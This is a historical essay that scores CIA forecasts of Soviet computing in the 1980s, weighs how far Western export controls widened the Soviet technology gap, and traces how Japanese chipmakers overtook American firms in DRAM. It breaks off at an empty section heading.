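The Elbrus-2 may not have deserved to be called a supercomputer. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) gives the ten-processor machine a speed of 94 megaflops, or 94 million arithmetic operations a second on numbers with fractional parts. The Cray-1, which Cray Research first delivered in 1976, had a peak of 160 megaflops, so the best Soviet machine in 1986 had about 59 percent of the peak speed of a machine ten years older. In 1985 the CIA had described the Soviet Union as having nothing in the class of the Cray-1, and by that standard it still had nothing in 1986. But the analysts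 had named the Elbrus-2 in advance as the likely first Soviet supercomputer, so it is fair to count it as one when judging their forecast.

Nominal speed could also make Soviet computers look better than they were. The PS-2000, which went into production in about 1981, had a theoretical peak of 200 million operations a second, higher than the Cray-1's. But it had up to 64 simple processing units that all carried out the same instruction at once, and it worked with short, 24-bit numbers. This suited the analysis of seismic data for oil exploration, but not much of the work for which scientists wanted a Cray. CIA analysts knew about the machine and discounted the speeds reported in the Soviet press. They found it easier to believe a more modest Soviet claim that the machine had halved the time needed for a modelling problem.

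The dates also make the Elbrus-2 look better than it was, because the early machines worked badly. Several built in 1985 were unusable, reportedly because the chips' ceramic frames cracked in the heat. Engineers had to replace about five chip modules a day on some early systems. Wolcott judged that the Elbrus-2 became acceptably reliable only in 1989, when better chips had replaced those modules. By then the factories had made about 100 processors, half of them in five full-sized installations. Nearly all the machines went to restricted sites, such as the nuclear weapons laboratory at Arzamas-16 and the space programme's Mission Control. A forecast of first delivery was right to within a year, but scientists had to wait three or four years longer for a dependable machine, and might not have been able to get one even then.

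The CIA had also warned that poor disks would hold the Elbrus back, and this seems to have been correct. The largest disk drives in series production in the Eastern bloc held about 317 megabytes and became available between 1984 and 1986, or later. They transferred 1.2 megabytes a second, although the data channels could carry four. In 1991 some Elbrus sites still had 100-megabyte drives.

Soviet officials did worse than the CIA at predicting the progress of their own machines. In the late 1970s the Estonian Academy of Sciences announced that it would have an Elbrus-1, the slower predecessor of the Elbrus-2, by the end of 1980. Only parts of it had arrived by the end of 1981, and in 1982 the Academy expected the complete machine by 1984. It first ran in 1986, six years later than originally forecast, with a cooling unit bought from Finland. Wolcott notes that this was perhaps an extreme case,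 but an American analyst who trusted such announcements would have badly overrated Soviet industry.

In September 1986, when the Elbrus-2 was already running, CIA analysts reportedly predicted that the Soviet Union would have no machine comparable to the Cray-1 before the early 1990s. Soviet engineers had been working since 1980 on a close functional copy of the Cray-1, the Elektronika SSBIS or "Red Cray", under V. A. Melnikov, who had been chief engineer of the BESM-6. Its first prototype was ready in 1989. A second project, the Modular Pipeline Processor (MKP), was an original design that borrowed some of the Cray's ideas. Its designers were aiming for 1,000 megaflops from two processors, and the first full prototypes appeared in 1990. The MKP passed state testing in about 1990, but customers had no money for it and production stopped after four machines.

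The 1986 forecast was therefore right if "have" means having a machine a customer could use, and a year or two too pessimistic if a prototype counts. The SSBIS's speed is uncertain. In *High-Performance Computing*, Goodman, Levin and colleagues list it at 16,000 megaflops, the same figure they give for Cray's latest 16-processor machine. The SSBIS figure must be a misprint, since the machine had one or two processors.

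The forecast might have failed if Soviet managers had chosen differently. In the early 1980s the Elbrus designers were working on an extra processor for the Elbrus-2, modelled on the Cray, with a theoretical peak of 125 megaflops. The institute replaced its director in 1984. The new director preferred general-purpose processors, and the project ended in 1986. Outside analysts had no access to such decisions and could only guess from past delays.

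A rough equivalent of the Cray-1 could be built in less than ten years. China began work on one in 1978, and its Galaxy-1 passed state testing in 1983 with a speed of 100 million instructions a second, two years before the Elbrus-2 was tested. China was also subject to Western export controls, and its computer industry was much smaller than the Soviet Union's. The CIA's forecasts for the Soviet Union were accurate because they reflected how Soviet institutes and factories performed. A forecast based only on how hard it was to copy a Cray would have predicted a Soviet equivalent several years too early.

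### Copies of the VAX, memory chips and mainframes

The CIA's most precise date was for a Soviet minicomputer that could run software written for Digital Equipment's VAX. The VAX, introduced in 1978, handled data in 32-bit pieces, where earlier minicomputers had used 16. An East European scientist said at a conference in 1981 that the Soviets were developing a VAX-compatible machine. CIA analysts wrote that "information is very sparse", but believed, based on past Soviet performance, that Soviet industry would produce one by the end of 1985. They thought the designers would find the later VAX-11/750 easier to copy than the original, because its central processor took up four circuit boards instead of 23.

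It is unclear how accurate the CIA's forecast was. The Soviet machine usually identified with the VAX, the SM-1700, seems to have gone into production in about 1987, which would make the forecast about two years too early. But a prototype may have worked before then, and the CIA did not say whether a prototype would count.

This forecast also shows a flaw in measuring the lag from pairs of matching products. In its 1985 paper, the CIA put the Soviet lag in 16-bit minicomputers at four to six years. The VAX was already seven years old and still had no Soviet equivalent, but the estimate didn't include it because this method needs a copy to compare with the original. The same was true of supercomputers, nine years after the first Cray. Leaving out the products that take longest to copy makes the average lag look shorter than it is. An analyst could correct for this by counting the missing VAX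 as "at least seven years" and revising the figure every year.

By late 1984, American and Japanese companies were producing 256K DRAM memory chips and had made prototypes of the 1-megabit chip. Soviet factories had probably made samples of the 64K chip by the early 1980s. CIA analysts thought Soviet factories would not put 256K chips into production until the late 1980s. Assuming that the existing lag of three to five years would continue gives the same forecast, since adding it to 1984 gives 1987 to 1989.

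The forecast can only provisionally be called right, because there is no firm date for the first Soviet volume production of 256K chips. The best evidence about what Soviet factories could do comes from Goodman and Levin's paper, written soon after the Soviet collapse. It is unusually well informed because three of its five authors were Russian specialists, including the head of computational mathematics at Arzamas-16. It reports that the industry had never reliably mass-produced chips with features smaller than 1.5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). A 256K chip was possible at that size, but manufacturers elsewhere generally used finer features for 1-megabit chips, so Soviet factories had probably not reached volume production of those by 1991.

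Even this is less certain because the paper equates 1.5 microns with about 30,000 transistors on a chip. A 256K memory chip needs at least one transistor for each of its 262,144 bits, so the paper's figure, read literally, would rule out 256K chips. The figure more likely refers to processors, which are much less densely packed than memory.

The CIA also expected Soviet and East European factories to start producing the third generation of Ryad mainframes within three years. This was a fairly easy forecast, because the analysts believed that the first of these machines, the ES-1036, was already in production in 1984. Wolcott lists it and the faster ES-1066 among computers that used a family of fast chips first developed for the Elbrus. The most advanced model on the CIA's list, the ES-1087, probably came later than the agency expected, because it used chips developed for the MKP and for the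 successor to the Elbrus-2. According to the *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, engineers made it by redesigning the circuits of the ES-1066 as large integrated chips, which was cheap but made the machine slower and larger than a new design would have been. With two processors it reached 15 million instructions a second on a standard mix of calculations.

The CIA put the odds of a major Soviet breakthrough in a field such as optical computing or optical storage at "about even", but it never defined "major", so the forecast can't be scored. Wolcott and Goodman mention no such breakthrough in their accounts of the 1980s and early 1990s, and Goodman and Levin describe Russian computer centres as still short of good storage. However, a defence ministry could have kept an advance secret.

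The agencies had been far less worried in 1983. They thought an unexpected advance that would give the Soviet Union a revolutionary military capability was unlikely in the next ten years, although they listed optical processing among the fields that concerned them most. The two judgements are compatible, since a breakthrough in optical storage would not have to revolutionise warfare. The two papers could still have given a policymaker very different ideas of how likely a surprise was.

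### How fast the gap grew

In the 1985 paper, CIA analysts also predicted that by 1986 the American lead would grow by one to three years in all major computer technologies. This is their hardest forecast to defend.

By the usual definition, a lag cannot grow by more than one year per year, and it grows that fast only if the follower makes no progress. The CIA's information ended in November 1984, so by the end of 1986 the lag could have increased by two years at most. An increase of three years was possible only in the CIA's measure, which compared delivery dates and could jump when a long-delayed Soviet product arrived. Such a jump was very unlikely in every technology at once. Elsewhere in the same paper, the analysts expected the lead to increase only "slightly" over the rest of the decade, which was much more plausible.

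The gap did grow in microprocessors, the component with the best later evidence. In 1984 the CIA estimated that lag at four to six years. Goodman and Levin's group found that by the early 1990s the industry had still not manufactured a single-chip microprocessor as complex as Intel's 386, which went on sale in 1985. The lag by 1992 was therefore at least seven years. That was an increase of at least one to three years, but over about eight years instead of two. The increase looks slightly larger when measured from the 1983 estimate, which put the microelectronics lag at three to five years.

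Among the fastest machines, the Soviet MKP of 1990 was designed for 1,000 megaflops, while Cray's newest machine in 1991 reached 16,000. The MKP's design speed was still more than ten times that of the Elbrus-2, which had come out about four years earlier. Soviet designers were making rapid progress, but they remained far behind because American designers were also advancing quickly.

The gap in raw speed may have mattered less to the highest-priority users than its size suggests. Russian scientists had put great effort into mathematical methods and programs that got more out of slow machines, and the paper, which was written by Russians, described these efforts as very successful. Its authors had an interest in saying so, since they were arguing for the sale of Western computers to Russia and offering Russian methods in return. Little about the methods had been published in the West, so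 few outsiders could check this claim.

### The scorecard

The table below gives the CIA's forecasts of March 1985, except where it names another source or date. "Too early" means that the event happened later than forecast, and "too late" that it happened sooner.

| Forecast | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No Soviet supercomputer before 1985 | Elbrus-2 in state testing in 1985 | Right |
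| First supercomputer probably by early 1988 | Ten-processor Elbrus-2 running in February 1986 | Right, if 59 percent of a Cray-1 is enough |
| A 32-bit minicomputer by the end of 1985 | Probably about 1987 | Probably too early |
| No 256K memory production until the late 1980s | No firm date | Probably right |
| Third-generation Ryads in production by early 1988 | Several models in production, the most advanced probably later | Mostly right |
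| About even odds of a major breakthrough, for example in optical computing | None known | Unscorable |
| American lead to grow by one to three years by 1986 | Lead in microprocessors grew by at least that much, but by 1992 | Right on direction, size unscorable but probably too large |
| No machine comparable to the Cray-1 before the early 1990s (September 1986) | Prototypes in 1989 and 1990, four MKPs built in the early 1990s | Right for machines in use, slightly too late for prototypes |
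| Overall military technology gap to narrow (National Intelligence Council, 1983) | No later measurement on the same basis | Unscorable |
| No overall Soviet parity by the 1990s (National Intelligence Council, 1983) | None | Right |

The CIA's forecasts were good, especially about what Soviet industry would not manage soon. When its analysts named a year by which Soviet industry would manage something, they were right about the Elbrus-2 but probably about two years too early on the VAX copy. They also seem to have underestimated Soviet progress on Cray-class prototypes by about two years. Errors that small would have made little difference to a decision about an export licence.

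This success is less impressive than it looks, however. Assuming that the Soviet lag would stay constant would have matched most of the CIA's results, including the date for 256K memory. Improving on that assumption required predicting that the lag would grow, which the CIA did, although it expected the change to come too quickly. The forecasts also aren't independent, because one agency made nearly all of them within 18 months, about a single country whose computer industry was habitually late. That most were right is therefore little evidence of how well the same methods would have worked for a country that was catching up.

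None of these analysts predicted how the Soviet effort to catch up would end. In June 1990 COCOM removed many mass-market computer products from its lists, according to the National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991). Soviet users could then more easily buy products that their own factories could not make, so the factories' lag became a poorer guide to the computers people used. Within a few years of the Soviet collapse, nearly all the old supercomputer programmes had stopped or were barely surviving. Goodman and colleagues found the head of the Elbrus programme, Boris Babayan, doing research in Moscow under contract to the American company Sun Microsystems. By then the leading Russian builder of high-speed machines was assembling them from 32 Intel processors.

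## Why the Soviet gap stayed open, and how much export denial had to do with it

Soviet computing trailed American computing for most of the Cold War, and the West refused throughout to sell the Soviet Union its best technology. The refusal kept the Soviets behind only if they wanted the technology, the West managed to keep it from them, and Soviet factories could have used it. It must also be true that other obstacles would not have kept the Soviets just as far behind if they had had free access.

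### The distance Soviet leaders chose

By the mid-1960s the United States had a very large lead in computers. Goodman found that the other non-communist industrial countries accepted this lead. They let American firms take large shares of their home markets, and their own manufacturers often built on American technology. Soviet leaders did not follow this course, partly because they wanted an independent capability in a strategic technology and partly because they saw little use for computers beyond scientific calculation. For years Soviet engineers also favoured analogue machines, which represent numbers by voltages or currents. These were simple to build and good at solving differential equations, but of little use for payrolls and inventories, which became the largest American market.

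The Soviet armed forces could have pushed industry to close more of the gap, and Goodman thinks they must have decided against it. Transistor technology spread quickly through the Western world, yet the first transistor version of the M-20, a computer the Soviet military used, appeared only in late 1964. By then IBM had built more than 14,000 of its transistorised 1400-series machines. The state also restricted foreign travel, which cut Soviet specialists off from the personal contacts that transfer know-how best. State secrecy also kept what they did learn from spreading within the country.

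This explains how the gap opened better than why it stayed open. From the late 1960s Soviet leaders wanted Western computer technology, and they bought, copied and stole it. The earlier isolation was also not clearly a free choice, since the embargo was already in force and a government that expects refusals has good reason to plan on doing without. Cappiello argues that changes in Western controls led to corresponding changes in Soviet policy in the 1960s. If so, some of the isolation that Goodman attributes to Moscow was a response to denial.

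### What the West refused

The best evidence that denial mattered concerns chips. In 1971 CIA analysts reported that the Soviets had tried repeatedly to buy whole factories for making integrated circuits, which put many components on one piece of silicon. The Soviets also wanted the means to mass-produce precise circuit boards. COCOM's rules and separate American controls had blocked both, and the Soviet electronics industry could not make enough integrated circuits for the Ryad computers.

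The Soviets also had trouble buying the finished machines they wanted most. The US Office of Technology Assessment judged in *Western Technology in the Soviet Union* that export controls often blocked sales of systems that Soviet industry found hardest to make, and that purchases would probably rise sharply if governments relaxed the rules. Recorded Western computer sales to the Soviet Union came to only $150 million between 1972 and 1977, although some industry experts thought the figure misleadingly low. Sales were also limited because the Soviets were short of Western currency and did not want to depend on foreign suppliers for something so important.

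The CIA's 1971 paper also contains a rare estimate of what would have happened without denial. The analysts thought that if the Soviets could buy modern production equipment and know-how, they might produce a computer suitable for economic data processing by 1975. It would still be a copy of a machine that American industry had learned to produce in 1964, so the analysts expected an 11-year lag even with Western help.

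The West did not sell the Soviets those factories, but two Soviet Ryad models were reportedly in production by May 1973, seven to eight years after IBM's originals. The industry therefore did better without the equipment than the CIA had expected it to do with the equipment, so denial is unlikely to have delayed the first Ryads by many years. Denial may have had more effect on how many were built, since Goodman notes that output in the early 1970s may have been only a third of what planners wanted.

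### What Soviet factories did with Western technology

Even when a foreign seller agreed to supply a plant, the plant could produce very little, as the plated-wire memory factory in Yerevan shows. The Office of Technology Assessment had one Soviet order for a computer-component plant on record, and it was probably this one. In its first 18 months the factory made less than 5 percent of the memory its rated capacity implied, a total of less than one megabyte.

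Even at full output, the Soviets would have been making a product their Japanese supplier no longer wanted to make. Companies are most willing to sell technology they no longer need, so a buyer can acquire a foreign factory and still be behind.

We can conclude little about Soviet industry as a whole from one factory's first 18 months, and its main trouble was the poor quality of Soviet metals. The car industry is a broader test, because the West was willing to sell it a modern plant. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union contracted with Fiat to build a huge factory at Tolyatti and spent about $550 million on Western equipment. About 2,500 Western technicians helped install and start it, and 2,500 Soviet technicians trained in Italy. The factory worked, but the Soviets renewed their contract with Fiat in 1970 and again in 1975. The Office of Technology Assessment took the renewals as a sign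 that the Soviets had not much improved the technology themselves, which an embargo cannot explain.

Western help could still raise output quickly. In 1968 the Soviet Union made 200 numerically controlled machine tools, which follow programmed instructions. By 1971, with help from Japanese, French and West German firms, it was making about 2,500 a year, more than the United States. The Office found no sign that Soviet engineers had improved on the designs. Western chip factories might likewise have given the Soviets many more chips without the ability to design the next generation.

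Much of the difficulty came from how planners rewarded managers. A computer factory's most important target was usually the number of central processors it built. Peripherals such as printers mattered less, and customer service less still. A manager who introduced a better product had to stop the line and risk missing the year's quota, and if the change succeeded, planners would raise the next year's quota. Factories also learned little from their users, whom planners assigned to them, whereas in the United States customers inspired many of the technical advances.

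CIA analysts found in 1971 that Soviet computers arrived with defects, and that users who repaired their own machines sometimes altered the circuits so much that programs written for the same model no longer ran on them. In the late 1970s, replacing a faulty part could still take a year. Another CIA paper found little demand for personal computers in Soviet plants, because managers had few reasons to risk adopting them.

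Gustafson's *Selling the Russians the Rope?* (1981), a study for the American research organisation RAND, concluded that these internal obstacles "dwarf" any embargo the West could devise. He thought imports could even prolong Soviet dependence by making reform seem less urgent. His evidence, a set of case studies of Soviet industrial reforms, supports the claim that the obstacles mattered more than an embargo would, but gives weaker support for how much more, because he did not measure an embargo's effect for comparison.

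### How copying keeps a follower behind

A country that copies finished products has to wait until those products exist. Soviet planners usually waited longer, until Western customers had shown which products were worth having, which saved them from spending money on the kinds that had failed in the West. For example, they decided to build the Ryad family of computers only after IBM's System/360 had clearly succeeded.

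The copier's engineers then have to find out how the product works, by taking it apart or by reading about it. CIA analysts judged that Ryad's developers gained more from IBM's technical information, both published and proprietary, than from the IBM machines they obtained. Next, the engineers have to adapt the design to parts and materials that their own factories can supply, which are often bigger, slower or less reliable. Finally, the factories have to learn to make it. East European officials put the average time from starting a copy to producing it in worthwhile quantities at five to seven years, by which time the leader is selling a newer product.

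Suppose the leader brings out a new generation every g years, and the copier waits w years after each generation's first delivery and then takes c years to make its copy. Each copy arrives with a lag of w + c years, which grows to w + c + g by the time the next copy arrives. With a wait of one year, six years of copying and six years between generations, the lag swings between 7 and 13 years and averages 10. This cycle repeats indefinitely, even though the copier's products improve as fast as the leader's. To narrow the gap, the copier must copy faster or begin designing its own products.

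Denial adds to c, because the copier has to work without the seller's drawings, tools and engineers. If it adds two years, the lag in this example would have swung between 5 and 11 years under free trade. The embargo thus raises the lag by a fixed amount, and makes it keep growing only if each generation is harder to copy without help than the one before.

Although Ryad's developers had the published information, they took as long as IBM had taken to do the original work. They showed prototypes of the small ES-1020 in 1971, but the machine went back to the Minsk factory for redesign within two months of the first small batch. The largest of the seven models went into production only in 1977, when the designers were already well into the next set of machines.

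Soviet factories may have copied chips faster in the 1970s than in the 1980s. CPU Shack's *The History of Angstrem Memory IC's in the USSR*, an enthusiast's account, dates mass production of a 4K DRAM at the Angstrem factory near Moscow to mid-1975, a year after Intel introduced its own. Angstrem released its 16K chip in 1978, again one year behind. These dates are hard to reconcile with the CIA's 1985 estimate that Soviet memory chips were three to five years behind, unless copying became slower as chips became denser.

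The Soviet gap might have stayed open even without export denial. An American expert panel concluded in the National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* that copying dense chips from samples was generally unproductive, because the result depends on a manufacturing process that cannot be worked out from the finished chip. The panel also noted that American firms needed considerable time to duplicate their own products in foreign subsidiaries, even with every process detail and all the equipment. Free trade would have shortened the time the Soviets needed to copy chips, but not eliminated it.

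### Why small output meant poor yield

A new chip production line usually makes mostly defective chips. Engineers raise the yield by repeatedly running wafers, testing the chips and changing a step in the process. A factory that processes a hundred times as many wafers finds the causes of failure much sooner.

Manufacturers often model costs with a learning curve, in which the cost of a working unit falls by a fixed percentage each time total output doubles. Suppose it falls by 20 percent. A producer with 100 times its rival's total output is 6.6 doublings ahead, so its unit cost is about a quarter of the rival's. With 1,000 times the output, it is about a ninth. In 1985, CIA analysts suspected that the non-communist world's microprocessor output was 100 to 1,000 times the Soviet Union's.

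*A Chip in the Curtain* (Wellman, 1989) quotes a Soviet institute director who said domestic microprocessor prices were ten times those elsewhere. Soviet prices were not a reliable measure of cost, but the figure is consistent with the price of the Agat, the Soviet version of the Apple computer. In 1984 a Soviet trade organisation quoted an American visitor $17,000 for an Agat, about ten times the price of an Apple. The Soviets gave up mass production of the Agat because of high costs and poor quality.

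High costs then hold output down. Computer makers who cannot get enough good chips design their machines around older parts, so the chip factory gets fewer orders for the new ones and learns more slowly. A company selling to the whole world, as Samsung later did, can break this cycle by finding more customers, but Soviet chipmakers sold mainly to a protected home market. Soviet computer factories also worked on a small scale. Western visitors in the early 1970s saw workers assembling machines in batches of about 20, with much of the work done by hand.

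Denial probably made this worse by keeping out automated equipment. It also protected Soviet chipmakers from foreign competition at home, which should have given them more orders, but they still produced too little.

### Smuggling and espionage

The Soviets could obtain technology that the West refused to export. In 1981 a KGB officer codenamed Farewell gave the West detailed records of Soviet efforts to collect foreign technology. According to the National Academies panel, Soviet collectors fully met more than 3,500 of the industrial ministries' requests for documents and equipment between 1976 and 1980, about half the total. Soviet officials estimated that about 70 percent of the acquired items were under Western export control.

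The ministries responsible for aviation and for armour and electro-optics saved the most on research. By Soviet calculations, the savings were worth $800 million, or more than 100,000 years of work by researchers. The panel warned that officials reporting to their superiors had reason to exaggerate, but also thought the calculation probably left out capital costs. The US Defense Department commissioned a separate estimate of Soviet gains, but the panel found neither the method nor the conclusions convincing.

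Smugglers brought in much of the equipment. Richard Mueller, a West German, reportedly had more than 75 firms in Western Europe and the United States at one point, many of them fronts. Between 1978 and 1983 he delivered computers and chipmaking equipment worth many millions of dollars. In late 1983 he tried to send the Soviets seven large VAX computers, which they could have used to design chips. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment, but some got through.

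For most kinds of computer, a few stolen ones would probably have made little difference. The panel worried more about machines that make other things, because a handful can raise the output of a whole industry. The best-known example was the sale by Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), Toshiba Machine supplied several milling machines that could cut complex shapes, Kongsberg provided their controls, and the Soviets used them to mass-produce quieter ship propellers, so the shipyards evidently could use the machines well.

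Despite this effort, the Soviet Union was still at least five to ten years behind in most key military technologies in 1990. Officials rated the United States ahead in 15 of 20 areas, compared with 13 in 1986, although the two lists covered slightly different technologies. The steady lag could mean either that the stolen technology did little good or that it kept the lag from growing.

Leaks in the export controls weaken the case that denial caused the whole gap. Soviet ministries were getting about half of what they asked for, and the controls were supposed to block most of it. In practice, the controls often made Western technology slower and more expensive to get rather than keeping it out.

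### Five technologies

Goodman's *The Impact of U.S. Export Controls on the Soviet Computer Industry* shows how differently controls could work out for five technologies: large scientific computers, magnetic disks, microelectronics, ferrite-core memory and software. Evidence from the CIA, the National Academies and Goodman's 1979 survey supports a rough judgment of how controls worked in each case.

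Controls were easiest to enforce on large scientific computers, because the machines were expensive and few. The 1987 panel thought an absolute embargo was possible only for products of this kind. Soviet scientists could not get the Cyber 76 they wanted, so denial clearly hurt them. It is less clear that denial held back Soviet computer builders, whose delays came from unreliable chips, poor disks and changes of policy inside their institutes. Denial may even have helped keep them in business, since nearly all their programmes ended or came close to ending once the embargo loosened and the state that paid for them collapsed.

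The Soviet lag in disk drives began with domestic problems. IBM introduced the first disk drive in 1956, but Soviet computers did not regularly have disks until 1973. Disks require precise mechanical parts, and the CIA blamed the poor state of Soviet peripherals on years of neglect of the business-machine industry. Bulgaria, which COCOM also restricted, had a large disk drive about four years before the Soviet Union did, although it entered the Ryad project with the weakest technology of any participant. Unless Bulgaria had better access to Western parts, the embargo cannot explain those four years of the Soviet Union's ten-year lag.

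Denial probably mattered most in microelectronics. The Soviets repeatedly tried to buy chip factories. Samples did not reveal how the chips were made, and smugglers could supply some tools but not a complete, working production line with experienced staff.

Ferrite-core memory, which stored each bit in a tiny magnetic ring threaded on wires, was the standard main memory of the 1960s. Soviet factories never made enough of it, and slow, inadequate core memory severely reduced the performance of even the BESM-6. By the 1970s core memory was an old technology that semiconductor memory was replacing in the West. The West therefore had little left to deny, and Soviet manufacturing was the more likely cause of the shortage.

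The link between export denial and the gap was weakest in software. Several East European countries had legally bought IBM computers with their programs, and had even been able to join IBM's main user group. Goodman thought there was no effective way to deny them the software or its documentation, and that a serious attempt would have hurt the United States more. The copied programs represented billions of dollars of work by IBM and its customers, but Soviet users had trouble running many of them because they lacked computer memory and trained staff.

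In 1985 the CIA put the Soviet lag at three to five years for memory chips and five to ten for large software systems. The West guarded chips more closely than software, so if denial had been the main cause of the gap, chips should have had the longer lag. The comparison is not a clean test, because Soviet planners gave chips high priority and spies looked for them. Without controls, the lag in chips might have been shorter still. But the software estimate shows that the Soviet system could fall five to ten years behind even in a technology the West could hardly withhold.

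### How far behind without denial

In 1983 the American intelligence agencies wrote that the Soviet habit of adopting Western designs would reinforce Soviet inferiority and dependence. Some officials worried that readers would conclude that the United States could keep the Soviets behind by selling them more technology. In the Director of Central Intelligence's *Prospects for Soviet Military Technology and Research and Development* (April 1985), the agencies rejected that conclusion. They predicted that if the transfers ended, Moscow would move researchers into the affected fields, but in some of them the Soviets would make no gains or would fall further behind.

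The agencies called their memorandum an interim report and gave no number of years. They also assumed an end to all transfers, including theft, which COCOM never came close to achieving. Their judgement is therefore evidence that Western technology helped the Soviets, but weaker evidence of how much the actual controls hurt them.

The evidence suggests that the embargo lengthened a lag the Soviet Union would have had anyway. It probably added little to the lag in mainframes and software, but it may have added several years in chips. It also kept some scientists from using the best computers. No one has measured the embargo's total effect well enough to put a figure on it.

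The Soviet record may also understate what denial can do to a more capable rival. Gustafson thought the case for controls was strongest where Soviet skills were already high, mainly in military industries, because engineers there could learn from what they imported. By the same reasoning, a country with good factories and demanding customers would lose more than the Soviet computer industry did if it were refused a machine, but it would also be much better at building its own.

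## Japanese memory chips: predictions and outcomes

Japanese chipmakers, like Soviet ones, began the 1950s behind the Americans, but by 1981 the Japanese were outselling American companies in the newest generation of memory chips. Japan faced no state embargo and only weak refusals from suppliers, so its record shows what a follower could do with access to most of the leader's technology. Figures from the early 1970s misleadingly suggested that Japan would remain an imitator, and by the late 1980s many American experts wrongly expected it to dominate the industry for good.

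### What Japanese firms could buy

AT&T, whose Bell Laboratories invented the transistor, published its methods, licensed its patents widely and encouraged companies to visit, rather than trying to keep the technology to itself. Langlois and Steinmueller explain in *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996* (1999) that the transistor was still immature, and that AT&T expected to gain more from other companies' improvements than it lost by sharing. Sony acquired the patents from Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, and brought out a transistor radio in August 1955, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*.

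Japanese companies in other industries were buying know-how too. By March 1957 they had signed 662 technical assistance contracts with foreign firms, 448 of them American. Such contracts often let Japanese engineers train in the foreign company's factories, or brought its specialists to Japan. The National Academies estimated that Japan spent $17 billion on imported technology over 33 years, far less than developing it at home would have cost.

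The integrated circuit was almost as easy to license. Texas Instruments and Fairchild, the American companies that both claimed the invention, settled their dispute in 1966 and offered licences to any company for 2 to 4 percent of the profits. European companies took licences almost entirely from American electronics groups like themselves, but Japanese companies also took them from the specialist chipmakers, which were advancing faster.

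Japanese firms could also buy chipmaking equipment. American companies held more than 90 percent of the international market for it in the early 1970s, according to *Defense Semiconductor Dependency* (1987), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department. Japanese factories must therefore have relied heavily on American tools then.

The best-documented refusal came from Texas Instruments, which denied Japanese firms its patent rights in the 1960s after the Japanese government rejected its request for a wholly owned subsidiary. The economist John Tilton recounts in *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971) that Japanese firms made integrated circuits anyway, and that administrative delays in Japan kept Texas Instruments from prosecuting them. By the time Texas Instruments agreed to license the patents in the late 1960s, its Japanese competitors had become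 skilled enough to make its entry into the market much harder. Refusing to license patents does little if the rival already knows how to make the product and its government won't enforce the patents.

Japan also restricted access to its own market. It set tariffs and quotas and essentially banned foreign companies from owning chip factories, so American firms could reach Japanese customers only by exporting or by selling their technology. Langlois and Steinmueller report that Japanese companies typically supplied about 90 percent of their home market. American firms supplied 50 to 70 percent of the European market, where they could build factories. Japan dropped the policy in the mid-1970s, shortly before its firms began to challenge the Americans.

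### Two and a half years behind

Tilton also measured Japan's lag. For each major semiconductor device that Japanese companies put into production between 1953 and 1968, he counted the years from the innovation to its first production in Japan.

| Company | Share of devices it made first in Japan | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Nippon Electric (NEC) | 46% | 2.25 years |
| Sony | 27% | 1.57 years |
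| Fujitsu | 15% | 4.75 years |
| Toshiba | 12% | 3.00 years |
| All four | 100% | 2.54 years |

The percentages are consistent with a list of 26 devices, so the averages for Toshiba and Fujitsu are based on only three or four devices each. Like the CIA's estimates for Soviet computers, the measure excludes output and any device not yet copied. But the lag was short compared with the three to seven years the CIA later found for Soviet microprocessors.

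Japan was also quick with the integrated circuit. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built his first one in 1958, and a Japanese government laboratory had a prototype in 1960, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Late 1960s*.

Other evidence from the period made Japan look weaker. Electronics (1965), an American trade magazine, reported that most Japanese semiconductors were made of germanium and went into consumer products such as radios. Germanium was cheap and easy to work with, but silicon suited computers and weapons better, and American manufacturers were switching to it by the mid-1960s. Japan had been a net exporter of transistors since 1956, but its imports grew 45 percent a year from 1961, overtook its exports in 1968, and stayed higher for eight years. In 1974 Japanese companies made about $560 million worth of integrated circuits, while American shipments came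 to about $2.1 billion. Some Japanese firms accused the Americans of dumping, meaning selling abroad at unfairly low prices.

An analyst in the early 1970s could reasonably have expected Japan to stay two or three years behind, or slip further. Few explicit forecasts survive to be scored, but companies' behaviour suggests they expected something similar. American firms are unlikely to have sold licences for a few percent of profits to companies they expected to lose to. Langlois and Steinmueller also find that the Japanese did not expect to overtake anyone soon, and saw their chip and computer industries as weak next to IBM.

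American opinion changed quickly at the end of the 1970s. According to a report for the U.S. Congress, a 1978 article suggested that the Japanese and other foreigners were stealing the American industry's secrets, and Congress held a series of hearings on chips, computers and trade with Japan in 1978 and 1979. American companies still had 74 percent of the world's integrated-circuit sales in 1978, and Japanese companies had 20 percent.

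### From 4K to 1M

DRAM chips show the reversal generation by generation. The shares below exclude companies such as IBM that made memory chips mainly for their own computers.

| Generation | Early dates | Who led the market |
|---|---|---|
| 4K | Intel's on sale in 1974 | American firms; Japanese share peaked at about a sixth |
| 16K | American chips on sale by about 1977 | American firms; Japanese share peaked at about two-fifths |
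| 64K | In volume production by 1981 | Japanese firms, from 1981 |
| 256K | Six Japanese companies showed chips in mid-1983 | Japanese firms |
| 1M | Arrived in volume in early 1987 | Japanese firms |

According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, Japan took the lead in 64K chips in 1981 and had 80 percent of all DRAM sales in 1987, mainly because of the 256K generation. American chipmakers that sold on the open market had nearly all of the most advanced DRAM business in the mid-1970s, but their share had since fallen to less than 5 percent.

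By the 256K generation, Japanese firms no longer trailed by the two and a half years that Tilton had found. *256K RAM chip samples out* (1983), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, described Hitachi, NEC, Fujitsu, Toshiba, Mitsubishi Electric and Oki demonstrating 256K chips at a Tokyo show. Motorola, Western Electric, Texas Instruments and IBM were said to be at an advanced stage of development at the time. Had the earlier lag persisted, the Japanese chips would have appeared at the end of 1985 at the earliest.

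By the next generation, the 1-megabit chip, American companies were behind Japanese ones. *Japanese setting the pace in chip production* reported in 1987 that the first large supplies of these chips were coming mostly from Japan. According to the Defense Science Board, only three American companies were making them, and two of those kept nearly all of their output. The same report put Soviet production at the 64K level, about five years behind the United States.

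### How Japan closed the gap

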